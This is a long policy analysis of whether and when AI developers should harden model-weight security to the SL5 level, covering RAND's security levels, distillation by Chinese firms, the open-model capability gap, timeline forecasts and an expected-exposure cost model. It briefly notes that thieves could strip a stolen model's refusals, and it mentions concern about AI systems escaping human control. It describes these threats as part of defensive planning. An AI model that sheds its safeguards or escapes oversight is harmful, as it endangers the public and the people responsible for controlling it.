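Better design could make security less burdensome. RAND thought that restricted interfaces could greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. Brundage wanted the strictest protection only for some models, and thought that governments and companies could share the cost of developing it. Some security tools also make work easier. Single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many programs, is safer and more convenient than a separate password for each. The Institute for Security and Technology wants its task force to find a form of SL5 that preserves productivity and national competitiveness.

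These replies are more convincing for people who run a model than for those who change it or study its internals. But most of the slowdown in research begins only when a developer imposes the restrictions, so it is no reason to delay building a secure data centre.

### Buying the wrong design

A developer that builds early may commit to equipment or rules that it later has to replace. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, because the field was new and experts were unsure how well many of the defences worked. Thiergart and colleagues present their SL5 standard as a first revision and say that AI data centres need updatable standards. Neither concludes that developers should wait, but both give cautious developers reasons to do so.

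Confidential computing shows what a developer can gain by waiting. In mid-2024, RAND described it as promising but not ready for production. Soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, Brundage reported that the available features did not yet scale to production-size models and had not been tested enough. NVIDIA's January 2026 system extended the protection to a whole rack of chips. A developer that designed its facility around 2024 chips would have bought weaker protection than one that waited.

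But waiting mainly helps with products that suppliers are already improving for other customers. A chip maker has little reason to add features that only SL5 requires until someone asks for them, so a developer that waits without asking may never get them.

Early work can also weaken security if it replaces mature products with new ones. RAND warned companies at SL1 that writing their own security tools was more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* raises a related problem at SL5, where a developer may use software only from extremely reliable suppliers or its own engineers. An internal replacement has far fewer users to find its flaws than a popular public tool. Writing it also takes extra engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw deliberately. This is an argument against rushing more than against starting early, because new software becomes safer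 only through use and testing.

People also need practice. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that protecting weights takes "years of preparation and practice to get right". The Apollo Research author expected that a security team that simply announced a finished SL5 system would be overwhelmed by requests from staff who could no longer do their jobs. Brundage proposed pilot projects, since nobody knows how cheap strong protection could become until someone tries it. A pilot also limits the loss if the design is wrong.

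AI Lab Watch accepted part of the case for waiting. Writing apparently in 2025, it thought that strong security was not yet necessary and that AI would greatly speed up some security work before it became necessary. But it thought the rest would probably be prohibitively expensive to complete in less than a couple of years. It suggested that companies focus for now on work that AI will not speed up much, and on work that would let AI do more of the remaining projects later. A developer following this advice might leave some code reviews until later but start planning a building now.

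How long a developer can wait depends on its timeline. If suitable chips improved every two years, a developer with ten years could skip several generations before choosing one, while a developer with three years could skip at most one, leaving a year to install the next.

### If AI changes the world slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products among people and organisations. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff and change how they work.

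Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Its benefits were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing their old machinery, and saw large gains only once they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is now two years old, but they think organisations would limit AI's effects even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

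Someone who accepts this forecast might infer that a stolen model would change the balance of power slowly, giving developers time to raise their security one level at a time. That inference goes beyond the essay, which is about public policy, not how a company should protect its data centres.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy conclusion is that governments should prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They list the theft of a model's weights among the sudden shocks that a resilient society should absorb. They warn that a society relying on nonproliferation would be poorly prepared if weights leaked, because it would have neglected its other defences. Most of their objections to nonproliferation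 do not apply directly to a company securing its own weights, because doing so does not stop anyone else from building or publishing a model.

Their later work makes the slow-diffusion argument harder to use against hardening. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, explains that only their forecast about jobs rests on slow diffusion. Their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. A spy agency that stole a model could likewise use it for hacking as soon as it had enough chips to run it.

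In the same essay, they say that nonproliferation could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and that investing in resilience is more urgent. Their examples of resilience include screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. They accept that a short delay can be useful, since testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Protecting weights might also give defenders time, and it need not compete with resilience unless both draw on the same money.

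Critics also doubt that AI's effects would stay slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It argues that the West must not slow the development of its defensive abilities while its adversaries speed up work on offensive ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard technical progress as easier to predict than its social effects. In their 2025 guide on the website AI as Normal Technology, they call Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about the technology "eerily accurate", though not those about its effect on society. When a state will want to steal a model depends mostly on what the model can do, so slow diffusion gives the developer more time only if the thief has to wait for it too. A developer could therefore expect AI to change the economy slowly and still plan its security around a much faster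 forecast of AI's abilities.

### Whether SL5 would stop a top state

RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 was enough against any attacker to those who thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Both views suggest that a developer worried about such operations should stop at SL3, either because further security is unnecessary or because it wouldn't help much.

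In an online discussion, one participant wanted SL5 in place by the time AI made AI research ten times faster. They took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that protection against a determined state did not exist.

The critic and the advocate were partly talking about different attackers. The critic first thought "top priority" meant one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities of any kind, comparable to its own survival. The advocate meant one of its three most important cyberattacks that year, as in RAND's OC5. Even against that smaller effort, the critic still thought it unreasonable to expect that a file would stay safe for two years while people were using it.

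One of the critic's reasons was that RAND's list of attacks left out many standard spying techniques, though the critic did not name them. Another was that documents defining security levels tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, and a developer can enforce a policy perfectly without realising it is wrong. The critic also thought that no company would accept SL5's rules on isolation and suppliers. In the critic's experience, organisations that refused a necessary measure usually adopted a much weaker one and pretended it was equivalent. This pattern is a serious challenge to Thiergart's plan to replace some of RAND's requirements with compensating controls.

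The advocate's target, an 80 to 90 per cent chance that the weights stay secure for two years, is stricter than Dean's level 5. If a state made a fresh, independent attempt every two months, each attempt could have only about a 1 to 2 per cent chance of success, whereas Dean's standard allows 5 per cent.

Neither participant offered evidence that could settle the question, such as a record of failed attacks on well-defended targets. Brundage gave two examples of valuable things that are used without being stolen. Governments keep nuclear weapons ready for use while protecting them from theft, and the companies that run the internet's trust system routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The comparison with keys is imperfect because a key is tiny and can stay inside a sealed device, while a large model runs across many chips. However, the model's size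 also makes it slower to copy. The examples show that a secret can be both useful and well protected, but they don't show that model weights would be safe from an OC5 operation.

The critic preferred preparing for the consequences of theft, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. But the critic doubted that companies would do this either, because it would mean admitting that their preventive measures would probably fail. The critic also thought that security strong enough to work would more or less shut a company down and let a competitor without it take the lead.

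Partial protection can be worth having. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that a leading state has its own reasons to keep a stolen model away from terrorists, so it might guard the model or share it only with allies. A developer that reached SL4 would probably keep out criminal gangs and most routine state operations, even if a top-priority operation could still succeed. SL3 and SL4 are therefore valuable on any timeline, even if a developer never reaches SL5. But they do little for people who mainly fear that theft would erase the American lead over China, because China is one of the few attackers that could still steal the model.

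### Secrecy and concentrated power

Some supporters of hardening worry about who would control a well-protected model. Ladish wanted heavy government involvement in SL5 and thought fewer, more centralised AI projects would be easier to defend. But he was "quite worried" about a government gaining a monopoly over one of the most powerful technologies ever made, and his own proposal could make that more likely. He called for ways to hold the government accountable but had no clear plan for doing so.

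Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. They were criticising nonproliferation, but strict security inside a company could similarly reduce the number of people who can study its best models.

Restricted interfaces would help with some of this research. Brundage noted that developers already let customers query models, and sometimes fine-tune them, without handing over the weights, and outside researchers could work the same way. Interpretability researchers would have more difficulty because they may need to take large amounts of data out of the protected area. They would probably have to work inside the secure facility with the developer's permission, which would give the developer a say in who examined its models. A developer that tightened security gradually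 would have more time to agree on terms for independent access before the strictest rules took effect.

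## How much would a state gain by stealing the weights?

Hardening would achieve little if rivals soon had an equally good model without stealing one. Chinese developers release models that are only a few months behind the best American ones, and anyone can download many of them. A sceptic could conclude that American developers would be spending billions of dollars to protect a lead that disappears within a year. Whether that is right depends on how far behind the rivals are, how they stay so close, and what a state could do with stolen weights that it could not do with its own country's models.

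### The measured gap

The usual way to measure the lead is to compare closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score. By that measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

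The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model to have the higher main score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

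The true gap is probably larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But some of that difference may come from poor hosting, which can lower a model's score. People who run private benchmarks often rely on outside companies to host the open models.

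Governments have tested hacking ability separately. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. The gap AISI measured had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so Chinese developers seemed to be catching up. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026, using a newer Z.ai model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking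 than the strongest closed American models.

The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese, so these lags are a reasonable guide to how far behind China's published models are. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute gave Congress a similar estimate from Epoch AI, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

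Even with a lag of this size, China has useful hacking tools of its own. In late October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A state can do this kind of work without stealing a model.

### Models the public has not seen

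All of these comparisons use models that developers have released or allowed outsiders to test. A state would rather steal a developer's best model, and Epoch AI warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable ones. Outsiders cannot measure how far ahead the unreleased models are.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and that an open model matches it four months after the release. A state that had the weights from the first day would be seven months ahead of anyone waiting to download an equivalent. The theft would save China less than that, because copying the file and setting up the model might take a month, and Chinese developers' own unreleased models might be a month ahead of those they publish. That leaves five months, or two if a limit on outgoing data added three months to the copying.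 Of these figures, only the four-month lag comes from measurement.

An average lag is also a poor guide to how long open models will take to catch up after a sudden advance. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and described their improvements in hacking ability as among the largest it had seen. It cautioned that its measured gap did not show whether future open models would make the same jump. If they take a year to make it, weights stolen soon after the advance would be worth far more than the average suggests.

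### What distillation copies and what it misses

Chinese companies stay close partly through their own research and partly, according to the American government, through distillation. To distil a rival's model, a company sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns involving millions of queries. Distillation requires only customer access to the rival's model, so protecting the weights does not prevent it.

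In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that Chinese companies were "conducting systematic extraction of proprietary functionalities and capabilities", as quoted by CyberScoop. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and accused them of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly spread their requests across accounts and platforms to avoid notice. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted.

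The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The agencies object to companies using it on an industrial scale to extract restricted abilities from someone else's model. China rejects the accusation. When the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

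If the agencies are right, distillation is also cheap. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, while RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a standard state operation. The company still has to pay for chips to train its own model, but it risks much less than a spy who tries to copy the weights.

But the copy is incomplete. The new model learns from the original's answers, so it may remain weak at anything its developer did not ask about. It usually cannot learn from reasoning that the original developer hides from customers, and it gets little direct help with dangerous tasks that the original model refuses. It also needs enough capacity to learn the skills. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in the April memo that distilled products could appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS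 International, an association of security professionals. This fits with open models' weaker results on private benchmarks, although their developers may also have tuned them to do well on the public ones.

Distillation also works only on models that the company can query. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, rivals have nothing to distil until the developer releases it or a similar one. A state that wanted the model sooner would have to steal it or the methods behind it.

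The measured lag may therefore depend on American developers continuing to sell access. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made several of the leading open models used to measure the lag, and the agencies accuse all three of distillation. If American developers blocked distillation, the lag might grow and the weights would become more attractive to steal. But blocking it has been difficult. According to ASIS International, a House Foreign Affairs Committee report found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries after American developers tightened their rules.

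### Algorithmic insights

A state could instead steal the methods for building a model. Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* puts an important algorithmic secret at about 1 kilobyte (roughly 170 words of English) and a model's weights at about 2 terabytes. Over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, it would take about 23 days to copy the weights and about a thousandth of a second to copy the secret.

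In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work on weights to these insights. They identified 44 ways to obtain the insights, in nine categories, and defined five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted thought that targeting people or exploiting the developer's careless procedures was highly feasible even for amateurs. Employees can accidentally give away a method at a conference or over dinner.

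Restricted software can confine weights but not insights, because researchers have to discuss insights, write them down and turn them into code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or computers hold a complete insight. The two lowest levels are mostly good professional practice, and the third adds formal classification of secrets and a programme against insider threats. The top two require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Those limits would probably disrupt daily work more than equally strong protection for weights.

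Insights could be very valuable to a country that is short of chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a year of new insights makes each chip about 2.8 times as useful. The 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek could reportedly get would then be as useful as about 45,000, still less than a quarter of the 200,000 it needed. Theft would add less than this, because Chinese researchers read the published work and make discoveries of their own.

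The weights can be worth guarding even if the insights leak, because a state that steals only insights still has to train a model, which takes chips and time, whereas a state with the weights can skip the training. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection for the weights as the first step in protecting insights. They still think a developer could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its insights. This would deny a state the finished model but would probably not stop it from learning how to build the next one.

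### The public record

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, Alper reported for Reuters. On 30 September 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, warning that theft by China could erase the American lead and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. He asked for records of attempted thefts and details of the companies' defences. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed.

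Senators Banks and Grassley had raised similar questions in their April letters, asking companies how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a question to Amazon about how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of them have privileged access to weights. The answer would give a rough idea of one possible route for spies, but nationality is a poor predictor of who would steal weights.

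The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A careful thief may leave no trace, and a state can run a stolen model in secret. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and its government may want to hide what it knows from the thief.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model's weights, and an 80 per cent chance that the public would not know about such a theft. If no theft is reported, they should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.94). If half of all thefts became public, the estimate should fall to about 18 per cent. The starting figures are invented, but the estimate changes little unless thefts usually come to light.

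Silence is no evidence that a theft has happened, either. One would expect silence if distillation had given Chinese companies most of what they wanted, or if their government did not yet think the models were worth a top-priority operation. Past restraint for either reason would also be weak evidence of what the state would do once developers kept a much better model to themselves.

### What only the weights provide

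Stolen weights give a state the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has never offered to customers. The state doesn't have to guess which questions to ask, and it can remove the trained refusals. It can also distil the model on its own machines without paying the developer or risking a closed account. Because it can see the probability the stolen model assigns to every possible next word, its own model has much more to learn from than the finished answers alone.

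To run the stolen model, the state still needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. If each chip stores 100 gigabytes, a 2-terabyte model takes at least 20 chips and a 10-terabyte model at least 100, so 16,000 chips could hold up to 800 copies of the smaller model or 160 of the larger one. In practice there would be fewer copies, because the chips also need memory for the work in progress, but each copy can handle many requests at once. Chips can't train a new model while they are running the stolen one.

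A state may need to run only a few copies of a stolen model for hacking. AISI's simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about $85 at commercial prices, so a thousand would cost $85,000. The simulation leaves out the active defenders that real networks have. Even so, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop a state from using a stolen model against its most important targets.

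Using stolen weights to speed up AI research takes a lot of computing power, because the state has to run many copies of the model and test their ideas. A country short of chips would therefore gain less from the model than its developer did. *AI 2027* allows for this, since China's research remains slower than America's even after China steals the weights.

A lead of a few months is also worth more when AI speeds up research. If the leader's AI triples the pace of research, a country four months behind lacks a year of ordinary progress instead of four months. A state that stole the model and could run it at scale would avoid falling that far behind, and could start making similar gains itself.

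### When protection is worth a state-level effort

These differences make protection much more valuable for some models than for others. The table compares what a state would have if it stole the weights with what it could get otherwise, assuming that the defences would work.

| The model | What theft would add | Is state-level hardening worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| On sale, with no unusually dangerous abilities | A few months' advantage over distillation and open models | Rarely |
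| Able to do serious harm in a way that no open model can | Immediate use without safeguards | Yes, if the harm could come before others match the model, or defenders need the time |
| Kept inside the company and speeding up AI research, when the thief has many chips | A large and growing gain in research | Yes, more than in any other case |
| Kept inside the company and speeding up AI research, when the thief has few chips | A strong hacking tool and a smaller gain in research | Probably, mainly because of the hacking |
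| Any of these, when another developer has a similar model with weak security | Almost nothing beyond what the weaker target offers | Only if both developers harden |

Ordinary commercial rivalry is a weak reason to build SL5. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. In AISI's figures, for example, the simulated attack that cost $85 with Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chinese companies can compete on these terms without stolen weights, so better security at American developers would not stop them.

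The case for hardening is much stronger for models with dangerous abilities, such as Mythos Preview, but the benefit may be temporary. If open models match those abilities seven months later, hardening will have given hospitals, banks and software companies seven months to repair their systems. That could help a great deal, but only if they use the time.

A developer would also not need to guard each model this closely forever. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the older weights are worth little to a state unless they still reveal something useful about how the developer works. The developer could then reserve its strictest protection for its newest models, so the secure facility would need room for only a few at a time.

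## When must work begin under different timelines?

A developer must decide when to start building defences without knowing when the first model worth a state's top-priority effort will exist. Forecasters have published dates for several related milestones, and in August 2026 central estimates within a single group still differed by more than two years. Which forecast is right matters much more for quick projects than for slow ones.

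### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the shortest timelines. In its April and August updates, it forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. This is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, meaning that each thought the Automated Coder was as likely as not to arrive by that date. Three months earlier, when they published their forecasting model, both had expected it more than a year later.

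By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030, and that of a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, was January 2029. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland were only five months apart on when the chance of an Automated Coder would reach 10 per cent (January and June 2027), but 40 years apart on when it would reach 90 per cent (April 2030 and October 2070). A developer that mainly fears being caught unprepared should care more about the early dates.

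The group's timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

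Their main new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. They cannot easily see the acceleration in released products either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but thought that Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out.

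The same blogger, thezvi, thought the new forecasts went somewhat too far, and in a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures, so he and METR were mostly describing different companies and could both be right.

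The event that matters here is the arrival of a model worth a state's top-priority effort, and none of these forecasters was predicting it. It could happen well before an Automated Coder exists, because a state might want a model for its hacking skills alone. It could also happen later, if a government is slow to see what a model can do or gets most of what it wants through distillation. If a state already gives today's best models top priority, the date has passed, and each year of waiting adds a full year of exposure regardless of when AGI is expected.

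### Expected exposure

A developer does not need to choose one arrival date. It can work out how long it would be exposed under each possible date and take the average, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

Expected exposure = average of max(0, start + lead time − arrival)

All three quantities are in years from today. The start plus the lead time is the date when the protection works, and subtracting the arrival date gives the length of the gap. The term "max(0, …)" turns a negative gap into zero because a developer that finishes ten years early is not exposed, and those spare years do not make up for finishing late in another scenario.

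The figures in this example are invented. The model arrives in 2, 5 or 15 years. Someone with short timelines gives these dates probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and someone with long timelines gives them 5, 25 and 70 per cent. The protection takes three years to build. If work starts today, it finishes one year after the earliest arrival date and before the other two. The expected exposure is then 0.6 years under short timelines and 0.05 years under long ones. If work starts in two years, it finishes in year 5, three years after the earliest date and just in time for the second. The table also shows the calculation for protection that takes five years to build.

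| Lead time | View | Exposure if work starts now | Exposure if work starts in two years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Short | 0.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 years | Long | 0.05 years | 0.15 years | 0.1 years |
| 5 years | Short | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | Long | 0.15 years | 0.75 years | 0.6 years |

With a three-year lead time, waiting adds twelve times as much exposure under short timelines as under long ones. With a five-year lead time, it adds only three times as much, because the person with long timelines must also consider an arrival in year 5. If the protection took 15 years, waiting would add two years of exposure under both timelines, and the two people could make the same decision without settling their disagreement about AI.

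The longer the lead time, the less the dispute about timelines matters. A short delay adds exposure equal to its length times the chance that the model arrives before the work is finished. Almost everyone thinks that chance is high for a very slow project and low for a very quick one. In the example, both people could put off a one-year measure for a year without adding any exposure.

The August forecasts give a similar result if an Automated Coder stands in for the model a state would want. A three-year programme begun that month would end in August 2029. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder more likely than not by then, and Lifland thought it somewhat less likely than not. A five-year programme would end in August 2031, by which time Kokotajlo put the chance above 90 per cent and Lifland put it above 50. Each month of delay to the five-year programme would add more than 0.9 months of expected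 exposure on Kokotajlo's forecast and more than half a month on Lifland's, so the two differ by less than a factor of two. Someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by August 2031 would expect delay to add much less exposure, provided that no state wanted a model before then.

Published estimates of how long the work takes include three years and five years, so the two sides have less to disagree about if they accept the longer estimates.

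### When waiting pays

Exposure does harm only if someone uses it to steal a model, and avoiding it costs money. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than the expected loss it adds, which is the added years of exposure multiplied by the yearly chance of theft and the loss from a theft. The chance should include only thefts that the protection would prevent. If SL5 would stop half of a state's attempts that would otherwise succeed, a developer should use half the yearly chance of theft without SL5.

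Suppose a developer is considering a $20 billion facility and can borrow at 5 per cent a year. Delaying the project two years saves about $2 billion in interest. The next table compares this saving with the expected loss from waiting, using the three-year lead time from the example. The chances and losses are again invented.

| Yearly chance of theft | Loss from a theft | Cost of waiting on the short view | Cost of waiting on the long view | Who should start now? |
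|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.05 billion | Neither |
| 10% | $50 billion | $6 billion | $0.5 billion | Only the person with short timelines |
| 20% | $200 billion | $48 billion | $4 billion | Both |

Someone with short timelines should therefore wait if theft is unlikely enough or would do little harm. Theft could do little harm if rivals can already download an equally good model, and it could be unlikely if a state has an easier target elsewhere. Someone with long timelines should start now if a theft would be very costly and a state is likely to attempt it as soon as the model exists. A longer lead time can also justify starting now. In the middle row, a lead time of five years would raise the cost of waiting under long timelines from $0.5 billion to $3 billion, which is more than the saving.

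The rule's answer also depends on the part of the work. In the middle row, the person with long timelines should put off building but still spend $50 million on early requirements for a chip maker, if sending them late would hold up the whole project and so cost $500 million.

A developer bears only part of the loss from a theft, so it may gain by waiting when society would not. If it bore a tenth of the loss, waiting would cost it only $0.6 billion on the short view in the middle row. So a developer's reluctance to start is weak evidence that its managers expect slow progress.

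The yearly chance of theft is probably the hardest number to estimate. Lifland and Halstead's group thought that China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights, but they were judging China's ability rather than estimating a yearly rate. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, a Saudi national whom the FBI then arrested. The case makes it more plausible that spies are targeting developers, but it doesn't establish a yearly rate, and a spy may be after something other than weights.

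People often find it easier to estimate the chance of theft over a whole period than for a single year. A 50 per cent chance that a state steals the weights during three years of exposure is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 21 per cent, since 0.79 cubed is about a half. At high yearly rates, the rule overstates the harm from waiting if the first theft does most of the damage. Three years at 30 per cent count as 0.9 thefts, but the chance of at least one theft is about 66 per cent.

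Waiting can also save more than interest, because the developer may learn that the facility is unnecessary or needs a different design. But forecasts can change faster than anyone can build. In comments quoted by thezvi, Lifland wrote that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A developer relying on the 2030 date would have lost three years of preparation time in a few days. It could avoid guessing the date by starting work when its models reach a measured level of ability, but it would still need enough warning to finish.

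### What the calculation leaves out

In the formula, a developer has no protection until the work is finished and full protection afterwards. In practice, some measures start working much earlier. If taking the quick measures now halves the yearly chance of theft, postponing the slow ones costs half as much. In the middle row of the table, the cost on the short view would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion. This supports closing basic gaps first, though in this example someone with short timelines should still start the slow work at once.

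AI may also shorten the work for a developer that starts later. If a two-year wait reduced the lead time from three years to two, the work would finish in year 4 instead of year 5, and waiting would add 0.6 years of exposure on the short view instead of 1.2. Waiting would add no exposure only if AI cut the lead time by the full two years, which is unlikely for buildings and chips. A developer cannot count on both slow AI progress and a lot of help from AI. If Naam is right about how AI performs on messy real work, the developer has more time than the shortest forecasts suggest, but people will have to do more of the work.

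Attackers can improve during the same period, so the yearly chance of theft may not be constant. A state might spend the first year placing an agent or learning how the developer's network works. If the chance rose from 5 per cent in the first year to 15 in the second and 40 in the third, finishing the work a year sooner would remove the most dangerous year. But a state that had planned ahead might steal the model in the first weeks, and the later years would then matter less.

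The last possibility is the biggest problem for people with the shortest timelines. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the middle of 2027, a three-year programme begun at the end of 2026 will finish two and a half years too late. Even Dean's twelve-month emergency effort would be six months late. By the formula, starting is still worthwhile, since each month saved removes a month of exposure. But those months may come after a state has taken the model, or after AI has changed the situation so much that the original plan no longer makes sense. The case for beginning a long project is strongest when the model is likely to arrive around the time the work could be finished, and weaker if the model will arrive long before then.

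A developer in that position can still introduce quick measures, or protect one small facility instead of the whole company. It can also try to delay the arrival. In the formula, delaying it by a year reduces exposure exactly as much as starting the work a year earlier. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they need to. He is worried mainly about AI systems that escape human control, but a slowdown would also give builders and chip makers time to finish. A company that slowed down alone would delay only its own models, and a state could target any competitor that kept going. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide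 pause, followed by an international agreement.

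## Should upgrades follow capability thresholds or fixed dates?

AI developers have mostly tied their security promises to capability thresholds, meaning they commit to raising security once testing shows that a model has a given ability. For example, a developer might promise stronger protection once a model can break into well-defended systems without human help. The alternative is calendar-driven hardening, in which each upgrade is due on a fixed date, whatever the models can do by then.

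Capability thresholds tie security spending to measured danger. If progress stalls, the developer does not pay for protection it doesn't need, and managers can point to a test result when researchers ask why their work has become harder. Fixed dates suit construction better, since a chip maker cannot deliver early when a model does unexpectedly well on a test. A developer that relies on a threshold may not get the alarming result until the building should already be finished.

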